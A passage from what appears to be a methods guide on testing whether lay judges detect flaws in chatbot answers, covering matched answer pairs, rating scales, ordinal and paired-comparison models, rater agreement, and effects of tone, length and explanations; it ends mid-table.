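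De Angelis also notes that a move either breaks a rule or doesn't, whereas the seven-point scale may have encouraged people to think in degrees. But participants in a pilot study had found even five points too few to express their opinions, so they were probably already thinking in degrees.

This objection matters less for studying AI answers than for the theory. A researcher who wants to know whether people notice that 42 days is less than 45 doesn't need them to have any particular rule in mind. It is enough that the mistake itself affects their ratings, rather than something that accompanies it.

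Zenker raises the more basic question of why it should matter whether lay people agree with a norm. Van Eemeren and colleagues themselves hold that lay judgements can neither prove nor refute the claim that their rules help to resolve disagreements. Zenker concludes that the results are useful mainly as a guide to further work, because differences between lay judgements and the theory show what people can and cannot do without training. A colleague suggested to him that a theory meant to improve how people argue is less likely to succeed if they reject its norms. Zenker is not persuaded, because he thinks a good rule remains good even when lay people reject it.

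The same reasoning applies to AI answers. A lay rating of 6.5 for the six-week answer is evidence about the judges and doesn't make the answer any better. Researchers have to use the expert standard to identify the flawed answer before they can use lay ratings to measure how well people detect flaws.

Zenker also calls the dialogues conspicuously simple and expects people to do worse with more realistic material. In a harder case from the same project, untrained participants could not reliably tell a sound *reductio ad absurdum* from a fallacious appeal to consequences. A reductio refutes a claim by showing that it leads to something absurd, while an appeal to consequences rejects a claim because its being true would be unwelcome. A chatbot would be appealing to consequences if it said the landlord can't have 45 days because the tenant needs the money for another flat.

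Garssen (2008) explains in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks* that the simplicity was deliberate, because the project studied what people think of clear violations and not how well they recognise hidden ones. He suggests that real attacks often go unnoticed because they resemble legitimate questions about expertise. In one of his examples, a Dutch journalist criticised a lawyer on television for having represented both a murdered businessman and that man's enemy. The lawyer replied that the journalist was a quizmaster who knew nothing about such matters. The journalist had never claimed any legal expertise, but neither the lawyer's interviewer nor later commentators objected.

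Mistakes in chatbot answers usually appear among correct statements and in a helpful tone, so they are more like the lawyer's reply than the remark about Fords. Realistic AI answers would therefore probably produce smaller differences than the one or two points found in the Amsterdam experiments.

### Writing and checking the pairs

The easiest way to make a pair is to start with a sound answer and change as little as possible. Correcting the deadline in the chatbot's original advice from 30 days to 45 also changes the conclusion, because the landlord still has three days left. Judges who sympathise with tenants might prefer the flawed version just because the tenant wins. Changing the tenant's wait from six weeks to seven avoids this problem, since both answers then favour the tenant.

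Experts should next read each version without knowing which is meant to be flawed, and say what, if anything, is wrong with it. It is not enough for them to agree that one version is worse, because that version may have more than one flaw. In a dialogue from the Amsterdam experiments, A accuses B of unethical conduct for not telling patients what they would be exposed to, and B replies that A is not a doctor and so knows nothing about ethics. De Angelis observes that this reply is a personal attack but also plainly unconvincing, since people who are not doctors can know that patients have a right to such information. People who give the reply a low rating could be responding to either fault.

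Other differences between the versions may be harder to see. After their first experiment, van Eemeren and colleagues found that twelve of the sixteen scientific dialogues began with a statement of fact, compared with two in each of the other settings. Perhaps the pupils had been stricter in science because they disliked attacks on facts. The researchers wrote 72 new dialogues, with equal numbers of factual statements, value judgements and calls to action in every setting, and the type of statement made no detectable difference. They could have avoided the extra study by tabulating such features beforehand. For AI answers, the table should include at least length, tone, topic, conclusion, and the number of figures and legal terms.

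A pretest can find differences the researcher has overlooked. Separate lay raters score the answers for politeness, clarity and friendliness, and say how much they agree with each conclusion before seeing any argument for it. If they find one version ruder or harder to read, the researcher can rewrite it before the main study. This is better than adjusting the results afterwards, which had an uncertain outcome in the case of politeness.

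The pretest should also try out the instructions. Telling judges to assume that all stated facts are true works well for the six-week answer, because it directs their attention to the inference. It would not work for the 30-day answer, because judges would have to accept its only fault, a false statement about the law, as true.

### Who sees which version

Anyone who saw the six-week and seven-week answers one after the other would spot the difference at once and guess what the study was about. Researchers avoid this by *counterbalancing*, which means giving different versions to different groups in a balanced way. With four versions of each answer, they need four groups:

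| Question about | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deposit | sound, plain | sound, polished | flawed, plain | flawed, polished |
| A parking fine | sound, polished | flawed, plain | flawed, polished | sound, plain |
| A gym contract | flawed, plain | flawed, polished | sound, plain | sound, polished |
| A delayed flight | flawed, polished | sound, plain | sound, polished | flawed, plain |

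Every judge rates one answer of each kind and never sees the same question twice. Each question contributes equally to all four means, so an unusually dull or emotional topic can't favour one of them. A study with 24 questions would repeat the pattern six times, and a computer would shuffle the answers separately for each judge.

In the first Amsterdam experiment, by contrast, every pupil rated all 48 dialogues, and the sound ones covered different topics from the attacks. The pupils therefore didn't see near-duplicates, but differences in topic could have affected how they rated sound replies relative to flawed ones.

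Also, three-quarters of the replies in that experiment were fallacious, which may have made the pupils more suspicious. A study of AI answers can add fillers so that the proportion of flawed answers is closer to what people see in ordinary use. The judges' patience limits the number of fillers. Most of the pupils finished 48 two-turn dialogues within 20 minutes, but chatbot answers take much longer to read.

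### Questions are a sample too

Most researchers know that results from ten judges may not hold for other people. Results from a few questions may not hold for other questions either, and recruiting more judges does nothing to help. Suppose the true sound–flawed difference varies from one pair of answers to another with standard deviation *p*, and from one judge to another with standard deviation *j*. With *k* pairs and *n* judges, the uncertainty in the average difference is roughly

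√(*p*²/*k* + *j*²/*n* + a remainder that shrinks as the number of ratings grows).

If *p* is 0.8 and there are four pairs, the first term alone gives an uncertainty of 0.8/√4 = 0.4 points, even with a million judges. A measured difference of 0.9 could easily have been 0.5 or 1.3 with four other questions. With 64 pairs, the uncertainty from this term falls to 0.1 points.

In the Amsterdam results, the difference between ratings of sound and flawed replies varied with both the raters and the dialogues. It was 2.36 points for the bank managers and 1.54 for the pupils. When other pupils rated the 72 new dialogues, it was 0.78 in one group and 1.13 in another, mainly because the new sound replies scored only about 4.7, whereas the original ones had scored 5.29. The choice of sound replies can thus affect the result as much as the choice of flawed ones.

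An analysis that treats only the judges as a sample can make a difference between particular items look like a general fact. *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), an early report of the first experiment, used such an analysis and found a clear difference between the breakfast-table and political dialogues. The 2009 book also treated the dialogues as a sample and found no reliable difference between the two settings. The early report compared the differences between sound and flawed items, whereas the book compared ratings of the attacks alone. Even so, the contrast is what one would expect if the early result depended partly on which dialogues the researchers happened to write. For AI answers, a statistical model should likewise let both judges and questions vary at random, and let the effect of the flaw differ between questions.

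### What cannot be fully matched

Even the pair about the deposit isn't perfectly matched, because the tenant in the sound version has waited a week longer and may get a little more sympathy. A researcher can check this by asking another group, before they see any answer, to rate how badly the landlord has behaved.

Omissions are harder to match. The chatbot's original advice failed to ask where the tenant lives. A sound version must include that question, which makes it longer and perhaps more considerate. The researcher could add a sentence to the flawed version to match the length, but that sentence would either be useless, which is itself a fault, or improve the flawed answer in another way. A reasonable compromise is to try several additions and check whether the difference in how people judge the sound and flawed versions stays about the same.

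Sometimes the flaw is in the answer's tone. If the law is unsettled, an answer that promises the tenant certain victory is worse than one that says the tenant will probably win, and the two can't be matched for confidence without removing the flaw. If judges rate the cautious answer higher, they may have recognised the overconfidence, or they may simply like cautious language. To tell which, the researcher needs a second pair about a settled point of law, where the confident answer is better. Judges who recognise overconfidence should now prefer the confident answer, while those who just like caution will choose the cautious one again.

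## Rating scales, comparisons and other ways of asking

Once the answers are ready, the researcher chooses how judges will respond to them. A judge could rate the six-week answer out of seven, say whether it is reasonable, choose between it and another answer, or explain in writing what is wrong with it. Each format produces a different kind of number, and it is easy to read too much into some of them.

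### Five- and seven-point scales

On a rating scale, the judge picks one of a few ordered options, and the researcher usually averages the choices. Scales are quick to use, and a judge with a mild doubt about the landlord's deadline can express it by choosing 5 instead of 6.

Averaging ratings assumes that all the steps on the scale are the same size. Suppose two judges each give one answer a 5, and give another answer a 3 and a 7. Both answers average 5, but they are equally good only if going from 3 to 5 is worth as much as going from 5 to 7. If the judges reserve 7 for exceptional answers, the second answer should score higher. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that nobody can verify whether judges see the steps as equal, and that averaging can therefore reverse people's true preference between two text-generating systems.

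Researchers often average ratings anyway, which treats the steps of the scale as equal. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) reviewed 94 papers from the 2024 meeting of CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Of the 527 statistical tests they could classify, 319 treated the steps as equal. In 154 of these, the researchers chose a non-parametric test that still subtracts or averages the ratings. It is unclear whether these researchers misunderstood what "non-parametric" means or deliberately treated the steps as equal.

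### Ordinal models

A *cumulative link model* avoids the problem by using only the order of the ratings. It supposes that a judge forms an impression of the answer, which can take any value, and then picks the point on the scale whose range contains that impression. The boundaries between these ranges are *cutpoints*. A seven-point scale has six of them, and the researcher estimates their positions from the data, so the steps can differ in size. In one line, the model is

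P(*Y* ≤ *k*) = *F*(*τ*ₖ − *Xβ*).

Here *Y* is the rating and *k* is any point on the scale below the top, so the left side is the chance of a rating of *k* or lower. *τ*ₖ is the cutpoint between *k* and the next point up. *X* records which answer the judge saw, say 0 for the sound one and 1 for the flawed one, and *β* is how far the flaw moves the average impression. *F* turns the result into a probability, often the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it.

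Syiem and Velloso explain the cutpoints with an example. If 10% of ratings are 1s, the first cutpoint is at −1.28, because 10% of the bell curve lies below that value. If another 15% are 2s, the second is at −0.67, which has 25% of the curve below it. Suppose these are the ratings of the sound answer, and that the flaw lowers the average impression by half a standard deviation (*β* = −0.5). The model then predicts that 1s will make up *F*(−1.28 + 0.5), or about 22%, of the flawed answer's ratings, and that 1s and 2s together will make up about 43%. (In practice, software estimates the cutpoints and *β* at the same time.)

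The choice of model matters especially when ratings bunch up at one end of the scale. Suppose the six cutpoints are at −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so that most ratings are high. The average impression is 1 for a plain sound answer and 0 for a plain flawed one, and polish adds 0.5 to both. The model predicts these mean ratings:

| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6.44 | 6.74 | 0.30 |
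| Flawed | 5.25 | 5.94 | 0.69 |
| Sound–flawed difference | 1.19 | 0.80 | |

Polish improved the judges' impressions of both answers by the same amount, but the sound answer's rating had less room to rise. A researcher who compared only the average ratings would wrongly conclude that polish made the judges worse at telling the answers apart. A cumulative link model fitted to enough of these ratings would correctly find no interaction between polish and soundness.

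The basic form of the model also depends on the assumption that a flaw shifts impressions by the same amount all along the scale. If half the judges notice that 42 days is less than 45 and the other half don't, the ratings of the flawed answer will split into a low group and a high group, and a single *β* will not describe either group. Extended versions allow the spread of impressions to differ between answers. Plotting the ratings first is an easy way to see whether one is needed.

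It is less clear how often an ordinal model changes a study's conclusions. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed an experiment on virtual-reality training that compared four ways of learning a task. The original analysis had found no differences in how demanding people rated them. The ordinal model found two, in physical demand (p = 0.019) and stress (p = 0.037). But the reanalysis involved 27 comparisons, three for each of nine ratings, so one or two results this strong would be expected by chance.

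*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing users, analysed ratings from 1 to 7 both as ordinary numbers and as ordered categories. It argues that the two methods should give similar results when few ratings are at the ends of the scale. Few of its quality ratings were, but up to 37% of responses about understanding were at the top. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, warn that an analysis that treats ratings as ordinary numbers gives no sure sign when it has gone wrong. Running both analyses takes little extra work, so it seems sensible to do so.

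Using an ordinal model doesn't help if the researcher has already assumed equal steps between ratings. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared chatbots' answers with therapists' using an ordinal model with a term for each participant, to allow for some people rating more generously than others. But the researchers applied the model to the difference between two ratings, from −4 to 4. A difference of 1 could come from ratings of 2 and 3 or of 4 and 5, and the model treats these as the same.

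### Sliders and longer scales

With a slider, the judge drags a marker along a line and the software records a number, often from 0 to 100. Few judges could explain why an answer deserves 73 and not 71, so the extra values may not make a slider more precise than a seven-point scale. Many will choose round numbers, and the marker's starting position may influence where they leave it. Moving from 90 to 100 can also mean more to a judge than moving from 50 to 60.

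Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of the scale matters. Twelve graduate students rated 150 items, including chatbot answers and summaries, three times each, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The reliability of the students' average rating, where 1 is perfect, was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively, so the longest scale did not improve reliability. Overall, the students' ratings agreed best with those of language models on the 0–5 scale, though not for every kind of item.

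These results don't show whether a five-point scale is better than a seven-point or 100-point one, because the students could use fractions on every scale. Someone who wanted to give 73 out of 100 could give 3.65 out of 5. The study therefore tested the effect of the scale's endpoints, not the number of options. Li and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people rated language more consistently on finer scales than on coarse ones.

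### Yes-or-no verdicts

A yes-or-no question is easy to understand and gives the researcher a percentage. If judges approve 95% of sound answers and 60% of flawed ones, they are lenient but can still tell the two apart to some extent.

The percentage shows how many people approve, not how strongly. If 90% of judges call the deposit answer reasonable, those judges may all think it excellent or all think it barely good enough. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) raises this problem about a public dataset of offensive comments, whose scores are the proportion of people who marked each comment as toxic. The language models' ratings matched these scores less well than they matched some other human ratings, possibly because the models were rating how toxic each comment was rather than how many people would call it toxic.

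Judges also set their own threshold for "yes". Two people can have the same impression of an answer and give opposite verdicts, because one approves of anything short of absurd and the other wants every exception covered.

### Choosing between two answers

In a paired comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. This avoids the problem of thresholds, since a strict judge and a lenient one can make the same choice. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which cites earlier work, people often agree more when comparing answers than when scoring them, because comparing is easier. Raw agreement percentages exaggerate this advantage, however, because two judges choosing at random would agree half the time when comparing two answers but only one time in seven when using a seven-point scale.

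The Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses to rank chatbots, turns many such choices into a score *θ* for each answer or system:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*_A − *θ*_B))).

If A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, A should win about 62% of the time, and if it is 1 higher, about 73%. So if A is 0.5 above B and B is 0.5 above C, the model predicts that A will beat C about 73% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. This saves a lot of work because people don't have to compare every pair, and 20 answers make 190 pairs.

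The prediction works only if one score is enough to describe each answer. Suppose most judges prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is kinder. No set of scores can reproduce those three results. Because length can also influence the choices, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) limited one follow-up test to pairs of similar length. Other researchers add terms for style to the formula.

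An answer can win a comparison and still be unreasonable. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing, and no particular score marks where answers become acceptable. Suppose judges compare the six-week answer with one that says landlords may always keep the deposit. If 90% prefer the six-week answer, its score will be about 2.2 higher, but that answer will still treat 42 days as more than 45. Researchers can also ask about each answer separately, or let judges reject both, as Arena does.

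The result also depends on the questions people ask. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, on programming problems. With the original wording, GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons judged from a beginner's point of view. It won 77% after the problems were rewritten as a beginner might ask them, but only 6% after neutral rewording. Language models chose most of the winners (an answer that passed the programming tests automatically beat one that failed), so this is not direct evidence about people. But it shows how a ranking based on one set of questions could mislead someone who asks different ones. Itzhak and colleagues also made every comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, because an answer's position can affect the choice.

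### Estimates and behaviour

Participants can also give a number themselves, as Tobia's did for a landlord's notice, but this works only for questions with a numerical answer.

Researchers can also ask judges what other people would say, for example what percentage of tenants would find the answer reasonable. They can compare these estimates with tenants' actual verdicts and pay a bonus for accuracy. But a judge who notices the mistake about 42 days, and expects most tenants to miss it, should estimate a high percentage. The estimate then shows how convincing the judge thinks the answer is, but not that the judge found it unsound, so it is best to ask for the judge's own verdict as well.

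Researchers can also observe what people do. They could give each participant a small bonus for deciding correctly whether the tenant should demand the deposit now, and let them spend part of it on checking the deadline first. The number of participants who pay to check, and the amount they would pay, would indicate their trust in the answer. Participants have a reason to think carefully because their own money is involved.

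Behaviour depends on more than trust. One participant may check an answer because they dislike risk, and another may not bother because the bonus is tiny. The researcher still needs a matched control to learn whether people have noticed a flaw.

### Written reasons and merged criteria

A judge who gives the six-week answer 3 out of 7 may object to the arithmetic or simply dislike the tone. Asking for a written explanation can show which. But sorting the explanations into categories, as the Amsterdam researchers did, takes time and involves judgement, and some people may think of a reason only after choosing a number.

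The reasons raters give sometimes don't match their scores. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked three raters to assess answers from four chatbots in three rounds, each in a different month. (The paper's text and one of its tables give different lists of the four chatbots.) Two analysts first assessed the answers themselves, then studied the raters' scores and comments. A sixth person ran the sessions and hid the chatbots' names.

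| Round | Questions for the chatbots | The raters' task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 about real events, such as the 2024 Olympics | Rate separate criteria from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always") and explain the scores |
| 2 | 7 about everyday problems, such as a delayed bus | Use the same scale, with the names of the criteria removed and questions about clarity and satisfaction added |
| 3 | 6 designed to mislead, some about things that don't exist | Answer yes or no to questions about errors, with comments |

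Oliveira and colleagues at first rejected yes-or-no questions as too crude for cases such as an answer with three quotations, one of them irrelevant. They switched to yes-or-no questions for the last round because the detailed forms had proved very demanding.

The forms asked about correctness, depth, relevance, bias and other qualities separately, but the raters often mixed them up. In the first round, some comments given under correctness were about depth, bias or consistency. The analysts concluded that the raters had reduced the list to a few general impressions of how complete, clear and natural an answer was. Raters sometimes gave a high score along with a negative comment. When one chatbot planned a journey without giving a train timetable, one rater gave it the lowest score for relevance, another gave it a middling score for much the same reason, and the third gave it the highest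 score without comment.

Raters could also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In the third round, all three raters gave the same verdict on an answer about AI in schools, but one thought it was out of date, another thought it was incomplete, and the third thought it was off topic.

The raters' standards also seemed to drift. In the first round they mostly took the answers literally. In the second they paid more attention to references but had no consistent way of judging them, so they sometimes gave high scores to irrelevant or broken links and criticised good sources. Oliveira and colleagues believe the raters relied more on appearances as the work became harder. When a chatbot correctly said that a UNESCO charter did not exist but still listed the changes the charter had supposedly made, none of the raters objected.

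This evidence for drift is weak because the questions and forms also changed between rounds, and the companies may have updated their chatbots. The scores could have differed even if the raters' standards stayed the same. To detect drift, the researchers would have had to include some of the same answers in every round.

The study also had only six participants. All of them, including the three raters, were researchers in communication technologies at one Portuguese university and knew the study's purpose. The results show that educated people can merge criteria even when the form separates them, but not how often this happens or whether lay judges do it more or less. The finding also depends on how the two analysts interpreted the comments.

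A larger study could use matched answers to test whether raters merge criteria. The researcher would add accurate but unnecessary background about tenancy law to the deposit answer, leave its reasoning unchanged, and ask separate groups to rate the two versions for depth and correctness. Depth ratings should rise. If correctness ratings rise by a similar amount, the two questions probably measure much the same impression.

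### How far judges agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two judges give the same response, but lenient judges can score highly on it by chance. If two judges each approve 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this with the formula

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

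If those judges actually agree on 85% of answers, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which means they agree only slightly more often than expected by chance.

The correction for chance can be large in real studies as well. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) collected three human votes on each of 400 pairs of responses from AI caregiver agents, and compared the majority's choice with a language model's. The two choices matched in 81.3% of cases, but kappa was only 0.64, which implies that chance would have produced a match in nearly half of cases. The researchers measured agreement among the human voters with *Fleiss' kappa*, which works for more than two judges, and *Krippendorff's alpha*, which also allows for missing ratings and different kinds of scale.

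For ratings on a scale, a *weighted* kappa counts a disagreement between 1 and 3 as worse than one between 1 and 2. A *rank correlation* measures only how similarly the judges ordered the items. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), two people rated 300 passages of AI text on a five-point scale, with a weighted kappa of 0.324 and a rank correlation of 0.518. They may have had similar views about which passages were better, but one of them marked more harshly. That would hardly affect the choice of the best passage, but it would matter a great deal when deciding whether a passage deserves a 4.

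Agreement also depends on which items the researcher includes. Itzhak and colleagues had six graduate students make some of the comparisons in their study, and found 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.80 for the original programming problems. But they had chosen fairly short comparisons on which at least two language models had agreed. People would probably agree less on a random selection. They did agree less on the few rewritten problems, which had longer answers.

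### Adding more judges

A single lay rating contains a lot of chance variation, which averaging reduces. Suppose that 30% of the variation in individual ratings reflects differences between answers that all judges recognise, and the other 70% is random. The reliability of one judge is then 0.30. Averaging five judges leaves the 30% unchanged and divides the random part by five, from 70 to 14, so the reliability of the average is 30 / (30 + 14), or about 0.68. The *Spearman–Brown formula* expresses this for any number of judges *k* and any single-judge reliability *r*:

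reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With ten judges the reliability is 0.81, and with twenty it is 0.90, so the first few extra judges help most. A reliability of 0.81 means that the averages from two separate panels of ten should correlate at about 0.81.

The formula also works backwards, which is useful because published reliability figures often describe a whole panel. The average rating from Li and colleagues' twelve students had a reliability of 0.90 for answers to open-ended questions on the 0–5 scale, which implies about 0.43 for one student. For judging how similar two sentences are, the panel's 0.98 implies about 0.79 for one student. The figure for one judge is more relevant to a researcher who has only two or three judges per answer.

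Averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share. If every judge adds a point to polished answers, the average of a thousand judges' ratings of those answers will also be a point too high. Such a bias can even raise the measured reliability, because the formula includes the judges' agreement about which answers deserve the extra point. Finding the bias requires comparing matched answers, and correcting it may require expert ratings of some of the same items.

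## How length, tone and added explanations change the rating

Suppose a chatbot ends its advice about a rental deposit by citing a section of the housing statute. Many lay judges will rate the answer higher for this without looking the section up. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often flawed answers also include citations.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that the citation justifies. After seeing a feature, a judge should multiply the odds that the answer is sound by

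P(feature | sound answer) / P(feature | flawed answer).

If 60% of sound answers cite a statute and 30% of flawed ones do, the ratio of the two rates is 2. A judge who starts with even odds and then sees a citation should be about 67% sure that the answer is sound. The citation is useful evidence on average, but it misleads when the answer is flawed. If a developer makes the chatbot cite a statute every time, the ratio falls to 1. A citation that the judge hasn't checked is then no longer evidence that the answer is sound, even though it looks the same as before.

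Matched answers also bring the ratio down to 1. When a researcher adds a sympathetic opening to both the six-week and the seven-week answer, the opening can't help anyone tell them apart. Judges who rate both versions higher may be following a habit that works fairly well elsewhere, if writers who are careful about tone also tend to be careful about facts. So the experiment can show that a feature changes the rating, but not that the habit is a bad one.

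### Fluency, effort and confidence

Judges who can't or won't work through an explanation may go by how smoothly it reads. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reviews psychological research in which people preferred longer, more detailed explanations and found explanations compelling even when they had very little content. Superficial features had more influence on people who lacked time or knowledge, and lay judges in paid online studies often lack both.

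People may also take length as a sign of effort. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, mention this as one reason people might find chatbots' replies caring, but their results show that length can't be the whole explanation. They compared replies to 101 people who had asked for emotional support on Reddit. Replies by human writers with a background in psychology averaged 234 words and an empathy rating of 3.71, while replies from the language model Llama 3.1 averaged 147 words and a rating of 4.14.

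The models nearly always restated the person's message and said their feelings were normal. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people like this template, but did not test its parts separately. In the deposit case, a chatbot could open with "You moved out six weeks ago and have heard nothing, which must be frustrating." That opening is some evidence that the chatbot has processed the question correctly, but almost none that it has the right deadline.

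Confident wording is a fair sign of quality if the writer sounds sure only when they have good grounds. If a chatbot says "the landlord has lost the right to keep anything" in every case, its confidence doesn't help people judge the quality of the answer. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which some ways of expressing uncertainty, but not others, helped people decide when to rely on a language model.

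### Emotional wording

Rewriting an argument to be more emotional could distract readers from a flaw without changing the reasoning. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites, 40 for each of five fallacies, including personal attacks, circular claims and appeals to popularity. Language models wrote four emotional versions of each argument, bringing the total to 1,000 with the originals.

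The models used loaded words, a vivid image or a personal story. For example, one argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. The rewrite added a sentence about the joy of watching them dart around the room.

Three people recruited through Prolific, all with some higher education, read each argument. They picked a fallacy or "none" from a list, named the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated from 1 to 5 how convincing the argument was. Chen and colleagues combined the three fallacy choices into one verdict, usually by majority.

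People judged that about 91% of the original arguments and 86% of the rewrites contained a fallacy. They were also worse at naming the right fallacy in the rewrites. Chen and colleagues measured this with an *F1 score*, which for each fallacy combines the share of its examples that people found with the share of their identifications that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The average across the fallacies was 0.563 for the originals and about 0.48 for the rewrites, a drop of 14.5%. Scores were lower for rewrites with personal stories (0.468) or loaded words (0.473) than for those with vivid images (0.505).

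Extra length doesn't seem to have caused the drop. When Chen and colleagues grouped the rewrites by how much text the models had added, the groups with more added text tended to show smaller drops (rank correlation 0.62). This is a rough indication, because there were only about eight groups.

Ratings of convincingness rose by only 0.04 standard deviations. This may be partly because 59% of all the ratings were 1, the lowest possible. A very unconvincing argument can improve slightly without anyone raising their rating to 2.

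The study showed participants no sound arguments, so we can't tell whether they got worse at telling sound arguments from flawed ones or just became more likely to answer "none" to any argument. The F1 score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because extra "none" answers lower it too.

Some rewrites may also have changed the reasoning. In a preliminary check of 200 rewrites, 89% kept the original fallacy, and Chen and colleagues then used the models and methods that had preserved it best. But in one of their personal-story examples, the original argues in a circle that paranormal activity is real because the writer has experienced what can only be described as paranormal activity. The rewrite adds that the writer and some friends explored a haunted hotel and "captured some compelling evidence". The argument is still bad, but it is no longer merely circular, so a reader who picks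 a different fallacy may have read it carefully.

People's accuracy also varied with their own emotions. Their F1 score was 0.528 when they felt enjoyment, 0.437 when they felt nothing in particular, 0.337 when they felt sad and 0.283 when they felt afraid. Chen and colleagues suggest that fear and sadness impair reasoning. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who misses the flaw in an alarming argument has more reason to be alarmed by it.

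### The effect of a single word

Small changes in wording can affect whether people accept a fallacy. A *straw man* distorts an opponent's view to make it easier to attack. *What makes a straw man acceptable* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019) describes three experiments on how wording affects whether people accept a straw man.

Suppose a tenant says that landlords should itemise their deductions, because otherwise nobody can check them. A landlord could answer with a straw man that distorts the conclusion ("So we should never deduct anything") or the reason ("So you want to inspect all my accounts"). In the first experiment, people found a straw man more acceptable when it distorted the speaker's reason than when it distorted the conclusion. In another, they found it more acceptable when it echoed something the speaker had said explicitly than when it echoed something only implied.

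The remaining experiment found that a straw man was more acceptable when its two arguments were simply placed side by side than when a causal connective such as *puisque*, a French word for "since", joined them. In a conference paper from the same year, Schumann and colleagues report that *puisque* and *comme*, which can also mean "since", both made straw men less acceptable. When Schumann and colleagues tested four such connectives, each affected persuasiveness differently, which they explain by differences in meaning.

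Connectives such as "since" can attribute a reason to somebody else, as in "since you want to inspect all my accounts". Schumann and Zufferey (2020) propose that readers who see such a connective realise that the writer is trying to persuade them, which helps them notice when the writer has misrepresented an opponent's view (a straw man). Confirming this would require a comparison with matched texts that restate the view accurately, because the connective might only make readers warier in general. The effect may also be weaker for chatbots' advice, which seldom restates an opponent's view.

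### Ratings that stayed the same

Some changes in presentation don't affect people's ratings. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly studied language models that grade answers, but they also asked people whether the study's changes to the answers had affected quality. Some changes made an answer longer or shorter, or altered its tone. Others kept the original sentences and added an academic-style citation, a "citation needed" tag, or a note about earlier reviewers' opinions.

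Computer science graduate students compared each altered answer with the original and scored it from 1 ("much worse") to 5 ("much better"), with 3 meaning the two were equivalent. The mean scores for overall quality were 2.94 for changes in length, 2.97 for changes in tone and 2.96 for authority markers such as citations.

None of the scores for length or tone differed significantly from 3, but that alone is weak evidence that the changes had no effect, because a study with very few ratings would find no significant difference even if the effect were large. Xu and colleagues therefore also used an *equivalence test*, which checks whether any difference is small enough to ignore. The researcher first sets the size below which a difference counts as negligible, in this case 0.30 points either way. The test supports equivalence only if the data give good reason to reject both a true mean of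 2.70 or less and a true mean of 3.30 or more.

For changes in length, 250 pairs of answers had a mean of 2.94 and a standard deviation of 0.55. The standard error is 0.55/√250, or about 0.035. The two test statistics are

(2.94 − 2.70) / 0.035 ≈ 6.9 and (3.30 − 2.94) / 0.035 ≈ 10.3.

Both are far above the threshold of about 1.65 that the test requires. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.87 to 3.01, so the result would have passed even with a margin much narrower than 0.30.

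Several differences between the two studies could explain why this result seems to contradict the one on emotional wording. The most important may be that the graduate students saw both versions. Someone who reads two answers side by side can see that only the tone has changed and decide to ignore it, but a tenant sees only one answer and can't make that comparison.

The students also had more technical training than most lay judges, and the answers came from benchmarks with standard solutions. In one item, a man lies on soft moss and looks up at the trees, and the answer is that he is in a forest. Judges who already know the answer to a question like this have little need to rely on how it is presented.

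Some of the changes were mild, such as a few extra transitional phrases, but one hostile version of the forest answer described "wretched, damp moss" and a "miserable forest". If many of the sampled answers were like that, it is surprising that the students rated overall quality so close to 3, unless they thought the question was only about content.

The published means could also hide effects that cancel out, because the mean for each type of change combines the versions meant to look better with those meant to look worse. If a sample contained equal numbers of lengthened and shortened answers, and the students rated the lengthened ones 3.2 on average and the shortened ones 2.7, the mean would still be 2.95.

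The two studies may not disagree much. Emotional wording barely changed the convincingness ratings either. Its clearest effect was on whether people could name the fallacy, which Xu and colleagues didn't ask their students to do. A researcher could test most of these explanations by showing the same matched answers one at a time to one group of lay judges and in pairs to another, and asking both groups to rate each answer and point out any mistakes.

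### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives the judge something to check, so it is more than a surface feature. A bare "yes, the landlord must return the deposit" gives no reasons, so it makes sense to rate its justification poorly. But a judge who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of explanations and sources on 308 American adults recruited through Prolific. Each person got eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question they saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants weren't told that Theta was right only half the time. Its answer came by itself, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both an explanation and links. Participants then gave their own answer and rated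 how well Theta had justified its answer, from 1 to 7.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
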